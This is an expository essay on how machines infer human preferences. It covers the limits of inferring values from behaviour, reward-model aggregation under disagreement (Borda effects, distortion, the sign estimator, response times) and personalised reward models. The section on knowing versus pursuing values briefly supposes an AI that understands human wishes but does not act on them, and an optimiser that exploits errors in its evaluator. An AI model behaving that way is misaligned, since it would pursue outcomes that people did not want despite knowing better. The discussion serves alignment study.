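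They start from the fact that any correct explanation of Ana contains enough information to work out her policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for that policy. The silly explanations are hardly longer than that program. The one in which Ana is indifferent takes the policy and adds "and she wants nothing". Another gives her one point whenever she does what the policy specifies and has her collect as many points as she can, so that she wants exactly what she does and never makes a mistake. Reversing any explanation takes only a couple of minus signs. The silly explanations are therefore among the simplest available, and the sensible explanation is about as simple as its own opposite.

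The sensible explanation is probably also longer than the silly ones. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for various goods. A full account of people's preferences would have to specify how much of each price was due to this bias, why it was stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how it varied from person to person. Predicting what people will pay requires none of that detail. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer, and their evidence is that nobody has found a simple way to tell preferences from mistakes in several thousand years of trying. Simplicity also depends on the programming language, but designing a language in which the right explanation is the shortest would require already knowing that explanation.

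Looking inside a person's mind might help show what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, and Bob can beat it only if he holds two particular cards, but he is betting as if he does. Alice may stay in because she wants his money and trusts the odds, or because she fancies him, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and believes from his confidence that he has the cards. If Alice were a computer program, her code might show whether she had estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. With a human Alice, someone would have to work out which brain activity represents her estimate of her chance of winning. They could also watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards, but to learn anything from that they would have to assume that she is trying to get what she wants.

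A practical version of the problem arose in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), which used language models as the choosers and instructed them to have particular priorities. A statistical model that estimated priorities and decision errors together generally predicted new choices better than one that assumed the language models followed their instructions perfectly. But the gap between instructed and estimated priorities has several possible causes, and better predictions can't show which is right. The language models may have translated their instructions into choices in an unexpected way, or the tasks may not have distinguished well between similar priorities.

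### The assumptions that people share

The obvious objection is that people infer each other's preferences all the time. Ana can tell from Ben's behaviour what he wants, Ben will often confirm it, and she can use it to predict what he does next. Armstrong mostly accepts this objection in a later essay, *Is my result wrong*. He suggests that evolution has given people roughly the same mental machinery for interpreting each other, so Ana, Carla and even Ben himself reach similar conclusions about what Ben wants. Predictions based on these conclusions tend to be good because the abilities to interpret and predict behaviour evolved together.

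People can infer each other's preferences well from behaviour because they already agree, more or less, on what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call such agreements normative assumptions. Their result shows that nobody could have learned these assumptions from behaviour alone, so a machine has to get them from somewhere else.

Engineers often build their own judgements about what people want into a program without noticing. Armstrong's example is a team that trains a neural network on examples of clickbait and adjusts it until its answers look right. An article is clickbait only if people are likely to click on it but wouldn't really want to read it. The engineers judge for themselves what strangers would really want to read, and that judgement enters the program through their choice of examples. Armstrong doesn't object to this as long as they know they are doing it. People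 from different cultures don't always agree on such judgements. The psychologist Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans tended to explain someone's behaviour by their character, while Indians gave more weight to the circumstances. Armstrong also expects the ability people share for judging what others want to work badly in situations unlike those it evolved for, such as judging what an AI wants, or what a person who has redesigned their own mind wants.

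One reader of the essay objected that its argument proved too much, because swapping a few words would "prove" that computers don't have files. A physicist could predict everything a computer does from its particles without mentioning files, but files are still a good way to describe it. The reader suggested that a rough assumption would be enough to define human values, for example that what people do serves their values better than most other things they could have done.

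That assumption is hard to disagree with, and it rules out two of the three Anas in the table. The anti-rational Ana violates it at every meal, and the indifferent Ana finds no lunch better than any other. But it doesn't rule out an Ana who wants exactly what she chooses, however bad it is for her. If the curry with peanut oil gives her a headache every afternoon, this Ana wants the headache too. To rule her out, an observer has to consider something besides her purchases, such as her complaints about the headache. Treating complaints as evidence of what she wants is another normative assumption, though almost everybody shares it.

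So designers need some assumptions about what mistakes look like. They can write these assumptions down, as Evans and his colleagues did for temptation and false belief, or have a machine learn them from what people say about each other's choices, as it could have done from the explanations of Alice's walk.

### Inferring values from other values

Choices are also limited as evidence because people never get to choose most of the things they care about. Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin would rather not have a scorpion in his bedroom tonight. De Font-Reaulx has never met the cousin, who may never have had to avoid one. The inference works because the cousin presumably values his health, and scorpions are bad for it.

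Statistics about other people can sometimes fill such gaps. Spotify, for example, can predict whether someone will like a band that she has never heard. But nobody has shown how they feel about a disaster of a kind that has never happened. De Font-Reaulx thinks that a machine could work out the answer from more basic values. His formula for the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x),

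where r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake, and Impact(o, x) is the difference that o makes, in her view, to the expected value of some other thing x that she cares about.

Suppose Miriam has no feelings about vaccines as such, but would count a bout of flu as −100. She believes that a flu shot would cut her risk this winter from 10% to 4%. Her expected loss is 10 without the shot and 4 with it, so the shot is worth 6 to her. If she believed she was immune, it would be worth nothing to her. Conversely, someone who sees Miriam getting the shot can infer that she wants to avoid the flu, and then guess that she would be glad if a coughing colleague worked from home.

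A simple utility function loses this information, just as "curry beats soup" left out Ana's reason for choosing curry. An inverse reinforcement learner might infer from her clinic visit that she enjoys being vaccinated, and therefore book her another appointment.

De Font-Reaulx concludes that human values are not irreducibly complex, contrary to what many AI safety researchers believe. His argument shortens the list of things a machine has to learn separately. If the list contains health, it doesn't need a separate entry for scorpions. But the machine still has to learn the basic values, and there may be a lot of them. The reasoning also depends on guesses about what a person believes and why she acts. Miriam may have had the shot only because her employer insisted, and some people keep scorpions as pets. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what a machine should do when a value rests on a mistake,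 such as a smoker's belief that smoking is harmless.

### What language models already know

Novels, advice columns and online arguments contain an enormous number of explanations of what people want and where they go wrong. Language models have trained on these explanations, so it would be surprising if the models had learned nothing about human preferences in general.

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) tested how well language models could predict Americans' average judgement of everyday behaviour in different situations. GPT-4.5's predictions accounted for 89% of the variation in these averages, and GPT-5's for 91%. GPT-4.5 was more accurate than nearly all of the study's participants. The models made systematic errors, however, which repeated asking wouldn't remove, and the test covered unwritten rules that most Americans know. The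 results show that the models can predict well what people think on average, which is a large part of the first role, but Ana's judgement may differ from the average.

Knowing which reasons are plausible also helps a program learn from choices. If a student picks Brown University over Penn State, anyone can guess that she liked its smaller classes, not its earlier place in the alphabet. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) points out that a standard reward model lacks this common sense. It represents each option as thousands of numbers and treats every difference between two options as an equally likely cause of the choice. But a language model asked to explain the choice in words will usually give sensible reasons.

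Their method transfers those reasons to the preference learner. A language model looks at many pairs of options and lists reasons for choosing each one. It then condenses the reasons into ten or fifteen themes, such as privacy for moral dilemmas or emotional depth for films, and compares options on each theme. Each option is described by 4,096 numbers. For each theme, the researchers find the direction in the space of these numbers that best matches it, and the learner considers only those directions.

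Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this on 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose films. A learner restricted to the themes predicted people's later choices significantly better than one restricted to random directions. Random directions are a weak baseline, but the result shows that the language model's reasons contained information about why these people chose as they did. The themes would have been of little use if people's reasons had nothing in common.

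Language models could also help account for people's mistakes. Evans and his colleagues' program could consider temptation and false beliefs only because its programmers had put them in. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a language model suggests what someone walking towards a restaurant might prefer and predicts what a person with each preference would probably do. The system then revises its estimate of the person's preferences as they move, much as an observer of Alice would. In a first study, it drew appropriate conclusions from the walker's movements. Restaurant choices are an easy test, however, because the walker could want only a few things.

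Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies to language models, which, like other programs, can't infer preferences from behaviour alone. But human text also contains judgements about behaviour. When a novelist writes that a character "should have known better", the sentence contains a judgement about what the character wanted and where she went wrong. Language models can learn people's normative assumptions from millions of such sentences and the disagreements between them. A model is therefore likely to be good at judging ordinary human situations, and less reliable in strange ones where people have written little and share few intuitions.

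### Knowing what people want and pursuing it

Researchers disagree about how much this knowledge helps to make AI safe. In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that GPT-4 was good news that some long-standing pessimists had failed to acknowledge. He mainly criticised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Barnett separates two problems: specifying a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person does, and building an AI that tries to maximise that function.

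Barnett thinks MIRI used to describe both as hard. Yudkowsky once wrote about a wish-granting device that is asked to get someone's mother out of a burning building. It throws her out, because the wish didn't specify that she should survive. Nate Soares of MIRI compared AI to the enchanted broom in the film *Fantasia*, which keeps filling a cauldron until the room floods. By 2023, Barnett says, anyone could ask GPT-4 whether such outcomes were good and get a sensible answer. He argues that because GPT-4 will state its judgements openly when asked, engineers could use a later version as the function that MIRI had thought so difficult to write. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about people.

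Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misunderstood the argument. He had always expected a superintelligent machine to be able to predict what people would approve of. The difficulty was getting the same information into the machine's preferences, so that it would act on it. That is a lot of information, because human values are complicated, and good predictions don't put it there. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The bearings would be useful if anyone could build the machine, but they don't make it much more likely that anyone will.

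Barnett's side responds to the point about complexity by arguing that once a language model can evaluate outcomes, a designer no longer has to get a thousand separate values into a machine. The designer would only have to make the machine pursue whatever the language model rates as good. A critic objected that one could just as easily build a machine that dials a random phone number and asks whoever answers, which nobody thinks would solve the problem. Others replied that a stranger would be slow and wouldn't understand the plan, whereas a language model can be part of the system and follow its reasoning as it goes.

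Both sides agree that a machine could know what people want without pursuing it, as a good salesman might. This is the inner alignment problem, which remained even in the thought experiment. Barnett's prediction has held up well on the narrower question of whether machines can learn what people generally want, and the 2025 study of social norms supports it. But a machine that searches hard for whatever a language model rates most highly may still find options that the model rates highly by mistake, as one of Katja Grace's readers warned.

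## What goes wrong when one model is fitted to people who disagree

A model that captures only what tends to matter to people in general uses a single utility function for everyone. When people disagree, the scores it learns are some compromise between their preferences. Engineers rarely choose this compromise deliberately; it follows from the formula they use to fit the data.

*Distributional Preference Learning* gives the example of a chatbot that helps American high school students apply to college. The company asks its users whether they like answers that mention the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families pay for college. Most users are well off and would rather read about something else, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This saves the majority a few seconds, but some low-income students may never learn how they could afford to go.

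### How weak preferences outvote strong ones

Suppose 60% of the students prefer a plain answer by 2 units of utility, and the other 40% prefer an answer that mentions the grant by 4 units. The plain answer's average advantage is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4, so the answer that mentions the grant is better on average.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a student in the first group picks the plain answer 88.1% of the time, and a student in the second group picks it 1.8% of the time. Over the whole population, the plain answer wins

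0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.018 = 0.536,

or about 54% of comparisons. A reward model that doesn't know who is judging has only this figure to go on. It concludes that the plain answer is better by ln(0.536/0.464), or about 0.14.

The mistake comes from the shape of the logistic curve, which is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. Raising a gap from 0 to 2 adds 38 percentage points to the chance of choosing the better option, but raising it from 2 to 4 adds only 10. If the low-income students cared twice as much about the grant, the plain answer would still win 52.9% of comparisons, and however much they cared, it would never win less than 52.8%. If the curve were a straight line that rose by 10 percentage points for each unit of utility, the plain answer would win 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 10% = 46%, and the model would rank the answers correctly.

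Training can magnify even a gap as small as 0.14. Suppose the original chatbot gives each answer half the time, and a constant sets the penalty for drifting from the original model. With a constant of 1, training on the learned scores raises the plain answer's share to 54%, while training on the true averages would lower it to 40%. With a constant of 0.1, which lets the chatbot change more, the shares are 81% and 2%.

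More data of the same kind wouldn't help. The plain answer would also win 54% of comparisons in a population where every student preferred it by 0.14. When each student judges one pair anonymously, this population and the original one produce the same data, although the plain answer is better on average in one and worse in the other. *Distributional Preference Learning* proves that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons.

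### The voting rule inside a reward model

With more than two options, the pooled model follows the Borda count, a voting rule that the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century. With three candidates, each voter gives two points to their favourite, one to their second choice and none to their last. Suppose five colleagues are choosing a dish for an office party. Three rank curry first, soup second and sandwiches last. The other two rank soup first, sandwiches second and curry last.

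| | Chosen over curry | Chosen over soup | Chosen over sandwiches | Average | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curry | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 6 |
| Soup | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 7 |
| Sandwiches | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 2 |

Soup wins, although three of the five prefer curry to soup. The points rank the dishes in the same order as the average share of comparisons each dish wins, which is how *Distributional Preference Learning* defines the Borda count. The paper proves that, with enough data and all pairs equally common, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to everyone's comparisons ranks the options by Borda count. This is because fitting adjusts the scores until each option's predicted average win rate matches its actual one. An option with a higher score always has a higher predicted win rate, so the scores end up in the same order as the actual win rates.

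Soup is a reasonable choice for the party, since it is nobody's least favourite. But curry wins instead if the organiser takes sandwiches off the list, or if sandwiches make up less than a fifth of the dishes drawn at random for the comparisons. In a chatbot's training data, the other answers that the engineers happened to show the raters play the same role as the sandwiches.

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated utilities for political groups from the answers, then calculated Borda counts for different mixes of options. Changing the mix could change the ranking for 306 questions and the winner for 136. These comparisons were simulated, but they suggest that a ranking can depend on how the data were collected, even when there are plenty of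 data.

In another of their examples, one kind of user values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. A second kind swaps the values for long and short. A third values the medium one at 1 and the others at 0. If the three kinds are equally common, long and short summaries each average 1.33 and medium ones average 1. Yet the medium summary wins 50.3% of its comparisons with either of the others, so the pooled model ranks it first. The margin is so small that a system with a strong penalty for drifting would barely move towards medium summaries.

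A Borda count also rewards lying. If the three colleagues who want curry pretended to like sandwiches better than soup, curry would win with 6 points, against 5 for sandwiches and 4 for soup. Raters could skew a reward model in the same way, though they would need some idea of what the other raters would say.

A pooled model still ranks options by average utility if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. That assumption is reasonable for differences caused by passing moods, but not for differences over the Pell Grant, which a minority of students need and the rest do not.

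### How much can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate the worst case. They give each person utilities between 0 and 1, and use a number β for how sharply choices respond to them. Distortion is the best possible average utility divided by the average utility that a method achieves. If each person makes one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

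(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

When β is 4, meaning that someone with the strongest possible preference chooses the option they prefer 98% of the time, this limit is about 2.1. So even with unlimited data, no method can guarantee much more than 48% of the best average utility.

In the proof, a small minority cares enormously about one option, while everyone else slightly prefers all the others to it. The sizes of the two groups make every comparison come out at 50%, so the data don't show which option the minority needs.

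Ordinary RLHF has a weaker guarantee. In the simplest setting, its distortion is at most the square of the limit, or about 4.3 when β is 4. If training also has to keep the model close to the original, the distortion can become exponentially worse as β grows. Nash learning from human feedback has the best possible guarantee in both settings. It looks for a mix of answers that wins at least half its comparisons against any other mix that training allows. Even with this guarantee, it can choose the wrong answer in a particular case. The plain answer wins 54% of comparisons with the grant answer, so without a penalty for drifting from the original model, Nash learning would choose it too.

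### Changing the penalty

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, keep the anonymous comparisons but change the penalty for wrong predictions. The usual penalty depends on how far apart the two options' scores are, while theirs depends only on whether the person chose the higher-scoring option. For the office party, the order that gets the most comparisons right is curry, soup, sandwiches, so including sandwiches no longer lifts soup above curry.

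The method recovers the order of average utilities if people's departures from the average are symmetric, with departures of any given size equally common in both directions. The option with the higher average utility then also wins most of its comparisons. The usual penalty can fail even under this condition. In a simplified setting, Aouad and colleagues show that it produces a weighted average of people's utilities that gives the least weight to the people whose choices are most predictable.

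The students' gaps are asymmetric around the average of −0.4, with the majority 2.4 above it and the minority 3.6 below. The plain answer still wins 54% of comparisons, so the sign estimator would also rank it first.

The sign estimator was tested on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each one was to prefer one chatbot answer to another. With 200,000 comparisons, the standard method's weights pointed 63° away from the true average weights, and the sign estimator's pointed 41° away. The sign estimator disagreed with the true average about which answer was better less than 8% of the time, compared with about 13% for the standard method. The simulated population wasn't perfectly symmetric, so the sign estimator seems to tolerate some departure from its assumption, but 41° is still a large error. The theory also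 suggests that further progress would be slow, because the guaranteed error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes eight times as much data.

### Measuring how long people take

Decision speed can reveal some of the strength of feeling that pooled choices hide, and psychologists often explain why with the drift-diffusion model. A person's impression of two options wobbles at random while drifting towards the one she prefers, and she chooses when it reaches a threshold. If r is the speed of the drift and a is the threshold, then

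P(A over B) = σ(2ar) and average time = a × tanh(ar) / r,

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The first formula is Bradley–Terry again, with a utility gap of 2ar.

If a is 1, the well-off students have a drift of 1 towards the plain answer and take 0.76 units of time on average. The low-income students have a drift of 2 in the opposite direction and average 0.48 units. An indifferent person would average 1 unit.

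Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use the fact that average choice divided by average time equals r, if we count A as 1 and B as −1. Response times help most when preferences are strong, because nearly everyone then chooses the same option and the size of the gap is hard to estimate from choices alone. But they assume that one reward function fits everyone once the data include all the relevant facts about each user. If we pool the students anonymously, the average choice is 0.071 and the average time is 0.65, which gives a drift of 0.11 towards the plain answer, although the true average drift is 0.2 towards the grant.

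Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, fix this by multiplying each choice, before averaging, by a weight that depends on its response time and is very large for the fastest choices. They prove that, for a given threshold, exactly one smooth weighting function gives the right average for every possible mix of people. For the students, the weighted average would be 0.2 towards the grant, which gives the correct utility gap of 0.4. The method works without a record of who the students are, even if each of them judges just one pair.

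The method assumes that everyone has the same threshold, which the program estimates from response times. If the low-income students are more cautious or are reading in a second language, they will take longer to respond and seem to care less than they do.

Echenique and her colleagues tested the methods on real choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. They compared each method's estimate with the average of separate estimates for each person, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The new method scored about 0.998, but the choice-only method already scored 0.993 to 0.994, which left little room for improvement on this task. Two sums of money are also much quicker to read than two chatbot answers, whose length could affect response time as much as the reader's preference does.

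*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks comparisons from fastest to slowest within a group, such as all those by one rater, so that fast readers aren't compared with slow ones. It then learns larger utility gaps for the faster comparisons. In simulations, it matched the standard method's results with 61% to 83% of the data. Its language experiment used agreement between raters, not response times, as the sign of a strong preference. Ranking within each rater can show only which of Ana's own preferences are strongest, and the grant example requires knowing whether she feels more strongly than Ben.

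### Asking every kind of person

A company that knows something about its raters can do better. Even two judgements from the same person help, because they can separate real disagreement from noise. Shirali and colleagues use such linked judgements to estimate how much people differ, then correct direct preference optimisation for those differences. The correction is approximate, but it moved the results closer to the right answer in a small simulation.

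They also have a method that gives exactly the right answer with enough data. It needs one rater of each type to judge every pair, and it keeps only the pairs on which all of them agree. This sounds like a strange way to learn from disagreement, but the arithmetic works. Suppose a panel has three well-off students and two low-income ones. Under Bradley–Terry, the chance that all five pick the plain answer, divided by the chance that all five pick the grant answer, is e raised to the sum of their gaps:

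e^(2 + 2 + 2 − 4 − 4) = e^(−2) = 0.135.

Taking the logarithm and dividing by five gives −0.4, the true average. But these five students would agree on only about one panel in 540, so the company would have to throw away 99.8% of its data.

Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train the language model directly on comparisons. Shirali and colleagues prove that if there are more than three types of people, no formula for these methods can also use the other panels and still be consistent, meaning that it reaches the right answer with enough data. A direct method therefore has to either give up consistency or need too much data, which statisticians call being sample-inefficient.

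A test of the consistent method used Llama-3-8B and three simulated types of user, who wanted long, short or medium-length text. The method raised agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9% for the reward model and from 67.4% to 71.7% for the trained language model. But the researchers avoided losing any pairs by simulating new judgements for each one until all three types agreed, which would be expensive with paid raters.

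To avoid this problem, they suggest training a separate reward model for each type, averaging the scores, and using the averages to relabel the data. This method uses every comparison and is consistent if each type's reward model is accurate. It requires more training and storage, and someone has to work out which type each rater belongs to.

### When everyone has to get the same thing

Reward models for different kinds of people could also solve the grant problem, by letting the chatbot give different students different answers. But Ana's canteen has only one fryer, so every diner gets the same oil. Suppose 60% of the diners prefer the taste of peanut oil by a gap of 2, and the other 40% get headaches from it, as Ana does, and prefer sunflower oil by a gap of 4. Even if the cook knew this, he would still have to decide whose preference to follow.

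One answer is to maximise average utility, which favours sunflower oil by 0.4. The economist John Harsanyi argued for this kind of rule. Suppose each person, and the machine choosing for them, maximises expected utility, they all share the same beliefs, and the machine prefers any option that everyone prefers. Harsanyi proved that the machine's utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. To justify equal weights, he imagined someone choosing without knowing who they would turn out to be. A person in that position, with a 60% chance of enjoying the taste and a 40% chance of a headache, would choose sunflower oil.

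Shirali and colleagues add a more technical reason. Adding 100 to all of Ben's utilities wouldn't change his choices, but it could change which diner counts as the worst off, and so which oil a cook would choose to help that diner most. The addition can't change which oil has the higher average utility. The researchers still describe the choice of rule as a social and political question, and accept that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

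Averaging still needs the common scale that choices don't supply. If the majority's gap were 4 on that scale, peanut oil would win by 0.8. Echenique and colleagues see response times as a way to compare how strongly different people feel. But a fast decision only shows that the choice was easy, and a choice can be easy even when little depends on it.

Even if we could solve that problem, averaging would still let many small pleasures outweigh a serious harm to a few people. If 95% of diners preferred peanut oil by 2 points and the other 5% had an allergy that made sunflower oil better for them by 30, peanut oil would win by 1.9 to 1.5. A simple average also counts preferences about other people's lives, so a few diners who felt strongly that nobody should eat meat could prevent everyone from eating it. *Whose Preferences?*, from Machine Learning from Human Preferences, uses the economist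 Amartya Sen's distinction between preferences about one's own outcomes and "nosy" preferences about what others choose.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an AI system should instead follow norms that suit its social role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those norms. Diners might agree that a canteen shouldn't serve food that makes its regular customers ill when there is a decent substitute. The cook would then choose sunflower oil whether 40% or 5% of the diners reacted badly to peanuts, without measuring anyone's utility. A norm that college advisers should mention financial aid to students who might qualify would also settle the Pell Grant case.

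They argue that much of RLHF already works this way, because companies often ask raters whether an answer is helpful or harmless rather than whether they like it. If ratings are evidence about a standard, there is less reason to give every rater an equal vote. If most raters don't recognise an insult to a minority, the company could give more weight to the people it targets. If most users would enjoy a chatbot that copied published stories, copyright holders could still have a veto.

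People may not agree on the norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that agreeing on a few standards is easier than agreeing on a scale for comparing everyone's utilities, and that people who can't agree can often use separate systems. This is convincing for chatbots, but not for a fryer that people have to share. They also suggest following the norms that people would agree to if they negotiated. A machine would have to predict what those norms would be, and a model that had learned mostly from one group could wrongly predict norms that favour that group.

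Actual agreements can favor one side too. Machine Learning from Human Preferences describes a hypothetical AI assistant that helps researchers review each other's papers. It could help a harsh reviewer be consistently harsh, or nudge her towards the community's standard of constructive criticism. Nudging her would protect authors, but the standard might mainly reflect how the dominant group likes to write.

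Norms also leave many choices open. If both oils were harmless and the diners disagreed only about the taste, the cook couldn't use a rule against making people ill to choose between them. He could reasonably pick the one with the higher average utility, because a mistake about the scale would only make the diners' lunch slightly worse.

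## The second role: learning what a particular person wants

A chatbot can adapt its answers to each person, unlike a canteen with one fryer, which has to use the same oil for everyone. For example, it can mention the Pell Grant only to students who need it. It has to identify those students quickly, because someone who must answer fifty questions before getting any help will probably go elsewhere. It can manage with a few answers if it already has general knowledge about people.

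Suppose a travel company has learned from past customers that there are two equally common types of traveller. When they can choose between a faster trip and a cheaper one, hurried travellers take the faster trip 90% of the time and thrifty travellers take it 20% of the time. A new customer books the faster trip. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she is hurried rises from 50% to

0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 82%.

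If she takes the faster trip again, it rises to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.04), or 95%. The company can then predict an 87% chance that she will take the faster trip next time.

A program that had no information about other travellers would learn more slowly. If it began by treating every frequency from 0% to 100% as equally likely, its prediction would rise to only 75% after she chose the faster trip twice, and would reach 87% only after she chose it six times in a row.

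The company can learn about the two types only from customers who have booked more than once. If it saw one choice from each customer, it would find that 55% chose the faster trip, but it would find the same if every customer took that trip 55% of the time. Two choices from each customer would distinguish these cases, because 42.5% of customers would take the faster trip both times if there are two types, but only about 30% would if all customers are alike. Methods for learning individual preferences therefore need records that show which choices came from the same person, although a random number can replace the person's name.

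### What it is worth to know the user

In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) imagine a subjective question with two possible answers, where 51% of people prefer one and 49% prefer the other. A chatbot that always gives the majority's answer leaves 49% of people unhappy every time. If it instead gives each answer in proportion to how many people prefer it, each person is unhappy about half the time.

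The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, compare this to a game. In the usual version, a player picks an answer and then finds out which user will receive it. In their version, the player knows the user before picking. Let z be the probability that a particular user prefers the first answer, and let E stand for the average over all users. The best possible success rates satisfy

E[max(z, 1 − z)] ≥ max(E[z], 1 − E[z]),

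with the player who knows the user on the left. For the travel company, z is 0.9 or 0.2. Without knowing the customer's type, it should always suggest the faster trip, and it will be right 55% of the time. If it knows the type, it will be right 90% of the time for hurried travellers and 80% for thrifty ones, an average of 85%. A single earlier choice already provides most of this gain. If the company simply suggests whatever the customer chose last time, it will be right 75% of the time.

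Knowing the user helps only if different users should get different answers. If thrifty travellers took the faster trip 60% of the time instead of 20%, the company should suggest that trip to everyone, and knowing each traveller's type wouldn't help.

### Shared features and individual weights

Barreto and colleagues propose a model in which everyone shares the same features but gives them different weights. The reward of an answer for a particular user is

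r = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_dφ_d,

where each φ is a feature of the answer and each w is the weight that this user gives it. Ana's and Ben's travel costs had the same form, but there the designer chose the features, whereas here a neural network has to discover them.

During training, the program adjusts the features and every rater's weights together until they predict the raters' comparisons as well as possible. Engineers then freeze the features. When a new user compares some answers, the program estimates only her weights, perhaps 32 numbers in a model with two billion, and she never has to explain what matters to her. This estimation is a standard statistical problem called logistic regression, which has no false optimum where the program could get stuck.

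To test the model, the researchers simulated users whose tastes they could control. They measured 13 properties of each answer, such as its length, its share of adverbs, and how many of its words were synonyms of words in the request. Each simulated user liked or disliked each property, so there were 8,192 possible users. The researchers trained the model on about 61,000 pairs of answers rated by 60 of these users, without specifying the properties, and then tested it on 500 other users.

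| Answers from the new user | 1 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 54.8% | 58.9% | 70.5% | 76.6% | 79.0% |

An ordinary reward model was right 62.6% of the time, so after five answers the personalised model was still less accurate than the ordinary one. A designer could probably avoid this by starting each new user with the average weights and changing them gradually, as the travel company does by starting from 50%.

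Adding individual weights to an ordinary reward model hardly helped. With ten answers from each new user, this version was right 62.9% of the time. Its features came from training that treated all raters as one person, and apparently didn't capture what the raters disagreed about. A company that wants to personalise its chatbot later therefore has to keep track of its raters from the start.

Barreto and colleagues also showed ten of a user's choices to two language models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, and asked them to predict the next one. Neither model did better than chance. The researchers suspect that the models ignored the examples and judged the answers by their usual standards, which have little to do with adverbs. Real tastes are usually easier to recognise, so newer models might do much better with real people.

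The simulated users were also more consistent than real ones. In the chatbot experiment that repeated its questions after three days, people's answers were about as consistent as they would be if each one matched their real preference 80% of the time. In information theory, such an answer carries only 28% as much information as a perfectly reliable one, so a real person might have to answer three or four times as many questions.

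To get closer to real people, the researchers used existing reward models in place of users, each trained on many people's ratings. They trained on all but one of these reward models and treated the last as a new user. With 50 answers, the personalised model matched or beat the ordinary one in most cases. But the test covered only fairly controversial pairs, because the researchers had removed those on which at most two of the reward models disagreed with the majority. They expect a larger advantage with individual people, whose tastes should vary more than group averages do, but they didn't test this.

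### More answers or more people

A company with money for 10,000 comparisons can ask 100 people to make 100 each, or 10,000 people to make one each. Barreto and colleagues prove a result that bears on this choice. Suppose m raters, drawn at random from the population, each make n comparisons. A model's average error on these comparisons will differ somewhat from its average error over the whole population. With 95% probability, the difference is at most

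(1/3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + B))],

where g is about 3.7. W measures how much the error varies between questions for the same person, and B measures how much the average error varies between people.

For example, suppose errors run from 0 to 1, W is 0.04 and B is 0.01. With one answer from each of 100 raters, the bound is 0.074. With 100 answers from each, it falls to 0.043. Infinitely many answers from the same raters would lower it only to 0.042, because n divides W but not B. Asking Ana a thousand more questions doesn't show us how Ben differs from her. With one answer from each of 10,000 raters, the bound falls to 0.006.

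In practice, though, a company would do better to collect a few answers from each of many people. With only one choice per customer, the travel company couldn't discover its two types, and a reward-feature model couldn't learn individual weights. The bound only describes how well a model's performance on the raters predicts its performance on everyone.

When people agree, a personalised model can do worse than an ordinary one. Suppose every customer would choose the train over the bus 70% of the time. A model that pools their choices will soon recommend the train to everyone. But about 22% of customers will have chosen the bus at least twice in their last three choices, so a model that uses only those three choices will wrongly recommend the bus to them.

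Barreto and colleagues show that this holds more generally. The personalised models they consider include every model that treats all users alike. If everyone has the same preferences, the best personalised model is no better than the best ordinary one, but the program may need more data to rule out the many extra bad models that might fit by luck. The amount of extra data grows only with the logarithm of the number of models, so personalisation may be worthwhile if people are likely to disagree. The need for more data could also help explain a result that Kang (2026) mentions in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*: Rezk and colleagues found in 2025 that methods without personalisation often did as well as personalised ones, or better.

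### Other designs

Every method for adapting to individuals combines information learned from many people with information learned from the individual. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues train a neural network called an encoder to turn two to eight of a user's answers into a short list of numbers that describes her. The reward model takes this list as an extra input. All users share the same encoder and reward model, but each has her own list.

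The encoder produces a range of possible lists with a probability for each, so the system can measure how uncertain it is about a user. Poddar and colleagues use this to pick the most informative questions. For example, asking travellers to choose between a faster trip and a cheaper one can distinguish the hurried from the thrifty, but asking about a direct train and one with four changes can't if both groups would choose the direct train. In a simulated control task, picking questions this way halved the number a user had to answer.

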